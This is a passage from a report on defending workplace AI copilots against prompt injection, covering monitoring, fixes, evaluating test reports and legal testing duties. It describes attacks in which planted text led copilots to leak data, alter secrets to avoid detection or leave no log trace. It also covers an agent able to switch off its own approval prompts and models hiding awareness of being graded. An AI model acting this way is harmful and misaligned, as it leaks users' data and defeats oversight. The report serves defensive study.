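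Bounties also reveal only the flaws that participants chose to look for. Forbes describes one participant who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 each. People working for such sums may prefer short, well-defined scenarios to a long project like the three months that EchoLeak's discoverers spent on one product. A company with an unusual connector can't assume that anyone has examined it, and may have to offer a reward specifically for testing it or hire a tester.

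### Watching the copilot in use

Testing can't cover every attack, so the company also needs to detect attacks on the deployed copilot. The most useful records are logs of tool calls and outgoing traffic. For each tool call, the log should include the arguments, the result, whether anyone approved the call, and which outside content was in the context. Without a record of that content, an investigator may see that the copilot sent a file but not which email caused it to.

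Automatic monitors check a very large number of harmless actions, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's copilots make a million tool calls a month and ten of them are part of attacks. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless calls will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, and staff may stop reading the alarms carefully.

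Planted decoy data produces far fewer false alarms. The security team might put a fake password in a document that the copilot can read but no employee needs. An alarm should go off if anyone tries the password or if it appears in outgoing mail, but not just because the copilot reads the document, since an ordinary search may retrieve it. Decoys won't catch an attacker who asks for one particular contract. An injection can also tell the model to alter a secret before sending it, as Microsoft's attack on Claude Code Action did, so that a search for the exact text finds nothing.

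A safety mechanism that flags an attack also has to stop the action, or alert someone who can. OrcaRouter (2026), which offers its own firewall for AI agents, cites a Dark Reading report about the flaw CVE-2026-21520. Text planted in a SharePoint field caused a Microsoft copilot to email customer data to an attacker. A safety mechanism flagged the attack, but the data was still sent.

Logs may not show a well-concealed attack. Elad Meged of Novee Security found several ways to extract secrets from Claude Code Action. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says the last one made no connection to an attacker's server, wrote no files and left no log entries. EchoLeak's data went out through a Microsoft service, so the targeted company's network records would have shown only familiar traffic. An empty log is better evidence that no attack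 occurred if the testers have first run a harmless version of the attack and confirmed that the log records it.

Monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy. A full record of a copilot's context includes private emails, unfinished drafts and perhaps questions about health or a dispute with a manager. It also gives attackers a new collection of sensitive data to steal. A company can reduce the intrusion by normally keeping only the tool's name, the destination and the amount of data sent, and storing the full text briefly or only for flagged sessions. But with less text, investigators will find it harder to work out what an attack did. Employees should know which records exist and who can read them.

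When monitoring or a report reveals an attack, the company needs a way to switch off the affected feature within minutes. Separate switches for images in answers, external email, each connector and automatic approval are better than a single switch for the whole copilot, because staff will hesitate to stop everyone's work over an unconfirmed report. The company should decide in advance who may use the switches at night, and practise using them, including on scheduled jobs and sessions already running, which might continue with the old settings. After switching a feature off, someone should test that it is really off, because the attempt can fail, as when Cline deleted the wrong access token after its vulnerability became public.

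### From a report to a fix

A company can learn about attacks only if people know where to report them. An employee who gets a strange answer should be able to send the whole conversation to the security team with one click. Outsiders need a published reporting policy. Gray Swan, for example, gives an email address and a list of the products covered, and asks researchers to include enough detail to reproduce the flaw, avoid other people's data and allow reasonable time before publishing. It promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith. For a copilot, a useful report also states the date, the model and app versions, and how many attempts succeeded. Otherwise the developer may try the attack once, see it fail and close the report.

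How quickly a fix protects users depends on where the flaw is. Microsoft patched EchoLeak on its own servers about four months after the first report, and ChatMate after about two. Such a fix reaches everyone at once, but customers usually can't inspect it and have to rely on a retest. A flaw in a program on the user's computer stays open until the user installs the update. One example was the setting that let Copilot's agent in VS Code turn off its own approval prompts. A customer therefore has to check which versions its programmers are running, including any older versions pinned by a project.

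A patch may also help attackers find the next flaw. Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported in Claude Code Action and paid him for it. But he learned from each patch where the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions had moved, and therefore where to look next. Meged argues that paying for one flaw at a time lets a developer treat each as closed when they share a cause, though he does not think the fixes were careless. The shared cause here, he says, is the way the harness decides what to trust. For example, one safeguard approves a command because it looks harmless, another step publishes the output by default, and together they leak a secret.

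Meged contrasts this with Google's response to a flaw in Gemini CLI, which did not enforce a restriction the operator had set. Google gave its advisory the highest possible severity, 10.0, and called the change an update to the "trust model", so users could tell that the problem was larger than one bug. Meged builds tools for automated security testing, so he benefits if companies decide that patches and bounties are not enough. Still, the repeated payments suggest that Anthropic considered his findings real. If one researcher breaks the same part of a product three times, the developer should examine that part's design before patching it again.

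A developer may decline to fix a flaw because it regards the behaviour as intended, blames the customer's configuration, or is about to retire the product, as Google was with Gemini CLI when it learned of Plugin4Shell. Similarly, OpenAI's bounty doesn't reward suggestions for general improvements to a product, which are the only remedy for some injection flaws. When a developer declines, the researcher has to decide whether to publish. Publication helps attackers, but it also lets customers protect themselves and can make the developer act, as it did with Cline.

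Customers can act before the developer agrees that there is a flaw. They can remove the permission that the attack needs, stop outsiders' text from reaching the copilot, or turn the feature off. If none of these is acceptable, someone with authority over the affected data should accept the risk in writing and set a date to review the decision. The attack stays in the regression test in the meantime, because a later update may fix the flaw or make it worse.

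## Judging a test report, and the rules that require testing

Most people who rely on tests of a copilot did not run them. A buyer compares vendors' documents, an auditor decides whether a company had good grounds for trusting its vendor, and a regulator decides whether the testing met a legal duty. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that AI developers still do much of the testing themselves, so a test report often comes from the company that sells the product.

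### Questions a report has to answer

1. Which versions of the model and app did the testers use, with which system prompt, tools, permissions and approval settings? Does the customer get the same ones?
2. Who or what attacked, with how many attempts and how much knowledge of the defences? Did the attacker adapt?
3. What counted as a success, and how well did the copilot do ordinary work in the same configuration?
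4. Which attacks succeeded, what did the developer change, and did the testers then try variations?
5. What did the testers leave out?
6. Who paid, who chose the scenarios, and could the sponsor have kept a bad result private?
7. Could the model tell that it was in a test?
8. Which date or change makes the results out of date?

Even a respected outside tester may have tested a different version from the one released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The released version could be more or less resistant to injection than the early one, since later training can raise or lower resistance.

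Reports sometimes give testing effort or relative improvement instead of results. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for the original GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers. That is about 12 hours per tester, but it doesn't show what they found. Google's card for Gemini 3 claimed increased resistance to injections without giving attack success rates for each type of work. Attack success rates that fall from 60% to 30% and from 2% to 1% have both halved, but only the product with the 1% rate is fit to read email from strangers.

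It matters who sponsored a test because a developer who commissions one can usually decide whether to publish the result. Published commissioned tests are therefore likely to show better results than unpublished ones. Gray Swan, which says it pays for its public tracker itself, lists a 64.7% injection rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Moonshot would have had little reason to publish that figure.

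A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic found that Opus 5 mentioned such suspicions less often than three earlier models, but an analysis of its internal workings revealed cases where it was aware of a grader and didn't mention it. Testers can reduce the problem by using copies of real work, and should report how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test.

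### The questions applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) answers some of these questions well. OpenAI states that it ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the production safeguards. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not produced any training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacker's style.

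The injection results are harder to interpret. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had safeguards on, but OpenAI doesn't describe them with these results or say whether Sol had them too. If Sol had none, part of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model. A company building its own copilot on Astra would need to know whether it gets the same safeguards.

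The results from OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red, look more favorable. The success rate of its indirect attacks fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra, a factor of 18, while the rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by a factor of about three. The two tests count success differently, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. But Astra, like Sol, had trained against GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's benchmark is again probably the better guide.

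Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 within 15 attempts aren't comparable, even though both come from a Gray Swan benchmark of the same name, because results depend on which attacks the tester used. Anthropic gives Sol 20.0% and OpenAI gives it 27.0%, because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used a larger set that included a later round.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cause harm in realistic office software when instructions were ambiguous and permissions complicated. By default, Astra receives a policy that tells it when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI writes that the policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes further, which is true of the overall rate:

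| Outcome | Astra without the policy | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy did not measurably reduce leaks, which are probably the greater worry for an office copilot. The rates could be higher with a hostile email in the mailbox, because these tests did not include prompt injection.

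OpenAI left out two injection tests that it had reported for earlier models, one on connectors and one on search and function calls, because recent models score too close to the maximum. The tests could still have caught a regression, so a company whose copilot relies on connectors has lost an easy way to notice one. The section on robustness also doesn't list the attacks that still work. The Gray Swan rate is an average over coding, tool use and computer use, so a buyer of a coding copilot can't work out the rate for coding alone.

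The injection results have no expiry date, and OpenAI has kept changing the card. It logged six changes in September. One corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and another warned that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. OpenAI also added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An auditor should therefore keep a dated copy of the card. Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by December, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The September results don't establish how that version behaves.

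### Who can run which tests

Even a perfect system card would leave out the customer's mailboxes, connectors and staff. Three parties share the work, and each can run tests that the others can't:

| Party | Tests that depend on its access | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Attacks that use the model's internal values or hidden reasoning, and comparisons between stages of training | Success rates for each type of work, known weaknesses, notice of new versions |
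| The maker of the copilot | A script in place of the model inside the real harness, checks of trust labels and filters, searches of the service's logs | The configuration it tested, a list of tools and injection points, notice of changes |
| The organisation that switches it on | Attacks on its own mix of connectors and permissions, decoys in its own files, its staff's responses to approval prompts | Reports of failures, with enough detail to reproduce them |

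The boundaries depend on the product. Anyone with enough computing power can examine the internals of a model released for download. Anthropic fills the first two roles for Claude Code. But GitHub Copilot runs models from several developers, and GitHub has to test each of them in its own harness.

Problems get missed when each party assumes that another has tested the combination. In the GitLost case, the customer had given a workflow access to private repositories, and GitHub had built an agent that would use that access for a stranger. Testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem.

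To do its share of the testing, the customer needs a contract that gives it permission to attack its own installation, notice before the model or default settings change, and access to logs after an incident. Without permission, an employee who plants a test injection may be breaking the service's terms. A small customer has little power to negotiate these rights, which is one reason to put some of them into law.

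### What the law requires in December 2026

Few rules mention prompt injection, and several of the most detailed documents are only advice.

| Rule or guidance | Addressed to | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing, incident reports | Binding since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15 and 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Testing before release, resistance to attack, later monitoring | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
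| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Binding since September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | The same manufacturers | Regular security tests | Binding from December 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data | Regular testing of security measures, as appropriate to the risk | Binding since 2018 |
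| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of the largest models | Published assessments of catastrophic risks | Binding since January 2026 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's list of risks, the UK's AI cyber security code | Developers and users | Adversarial testing, among much else | Voluntary |

Article 55 comes closest to a duty to red-team. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The recital that explains the article, reproduced in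 Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, calls for evaluation in particular before the model first goes on the market, whether it stands alone or is part of a product.

A developer that sells its model only as part of a finished copilot still has the duty. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that putting a model into one's own product counts as placing the model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that builds a copilot on someone else's model doesn't take on the duty just by using it.

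Article 55 also requires less than a buyer might expect, because the testing only has to identify systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that can spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market or on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Jailbreaks that help people build weapons or attack computer networks plainly qualify, but an injection that steals one company's contracts probably does not. Someone could argue that an email that works on every customer's copilot at once spreads at scale, but a developer that had tested only for weapons and network attacks would have a reasonable defence.

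Broader duties will apply to high-risk systems. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs. Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so a provider can't decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring the system after release, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents.

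None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

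Ordinary copilots will mostly stay outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the law covers specified uses, not every AI system in a sector. Those uses include sorting job applications, but not summarising mail or fixing bugs. If an employer has a general office copilot rank candidates, a use its maker never intended, Article 25 may give the employer the duties of a provider, including testing. The employer would then need to know whether hidden text in a CV can change the ranking, but would have only limited access to the product that produces it. Most employers would do best to block that use.

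The Cyber Resilience Act applies to more copilots because it covers software in general, though it may not cover a service that runs entirely online. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty depends on evidence of real exploitation, so EchoLeak probably would not have triggered it, because Microsoft found no victims. The malicious prompt in Amazon Q Developer probably would have required a report, because the Act also covers severe incidents, including those that can put malicious code into a product, whether or not the code runs.

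The oldest and most immediate testing duty for an organisation that deploys a copilot comes from Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires it to test its security measures regularly where the risk calls for it. A copilot that reads employees' mail handles a great deal of personal data. The article doesn't specify a method, but a regulator investigating a leak could still ask what the organisation had tested, and the vendor's system card would be a weak answer.

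The United States relies more on disclosure and advice. NIST, the federal standards agency, suggests red teaming for prompt injection in its 2024 profile on generative AI, but companies don't have to follow it. Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, under a White House memorandum of April 2025. California's Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an outside audit. California's privacy regulations require annual cybersecurity audits of some larger businesses, and the first reports are due in 2028. An auditor could reasonably include a copilot in one of these audits.

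OWASP recommends regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. The UK government's January 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security is voluntary, although it says developers "shall" test systems before release. It also recommends independent testers. A customer can make any of this advice binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract.

### Objections to compulsory testing

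One objection to compulsory tests is that they would create false assurance. When no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, the result led to a headline that Opus 5 might have solved the problem, and a regulator's certificate would carry more weight than a headline. Anthropic argued in November, according to Business Standard, that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Standard tests also become outdated quickly once developers train on them, so Article 55's requirements that methods be standardised and state of the art can conflict.

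Buyers already trust copilots that nobody has tested properly, and a test can prove a weakness even though it can't prove safety. Together, these points are the best answer to the objection to a duty to test and disclose failures. They don't justify a simple pass mark, because developers would learn to meet it and customers would read it as a guarantee.

Small firms have a different objection, which is cost. At invented prices of $1,500 a day for each tester, two testers working ten days on every monthly release would cost $360,000 a year. A large company could easily afford that, but a start-up might not survive it. Security companies would collect much of the money, so their support for compulsory audits deserves some suspicion. But the rules can require more testing where the risk is greater. An automated test of 1,530 runs at $1 each would cost about $18,000 over the same twelve releases,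 and scripted checks of permissions cost less. Article 55 already applies to the few companies that can train the largest models, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Cost remains a strong objection to requiring a full human red team for every release, but not to requiring basic checks of a product that can send its users' files to strangers.

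Others would rather spend the money on structural defences. They seem right that a company should remove an unnecessary permission rather than measure how often attackers abuse it, if it can afford only one. But structural defences can have gaps that only a test will show, like the one in Claude Code Action's sandbox. A sensible rule would let a company demonstrate that an outcome is impossible instead of measuring its rate. Article 15 leaves room for this, because it requires suitable measures against attacks without prescribing a particular test.

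The hardest objection to answer is that findings help attackers. Developers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software before anyone publishes it. But a weakness in a model may have no complete fix, and an attack that works on one model often works on others, so a published example can stay useful to criminals for a long time. Critics of the Cyber Resilience Act similarly worried that spies and thieves would target early reports of unpatched flaws. The Act lets national authorities delay passing on a report for good security reasons.

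Secrecy can also harm customers, who can't remove a dangerous permission if nobody tells them it's dangerous. Researchers have found workable compromises. Kumar and Maple published their success rates but withheld their prompts, and Dziemian and colleagues publicly released only attacks that had failed on every closed model. A rule can likewise require developers to publish rates, conditions and affected features, but share working attacks only with people who can fix the product or verify the result. Outsiders still can't check some claims for themselves under such a rule, so it matters more that whoever verifies them doesn't depend on the developer for money.
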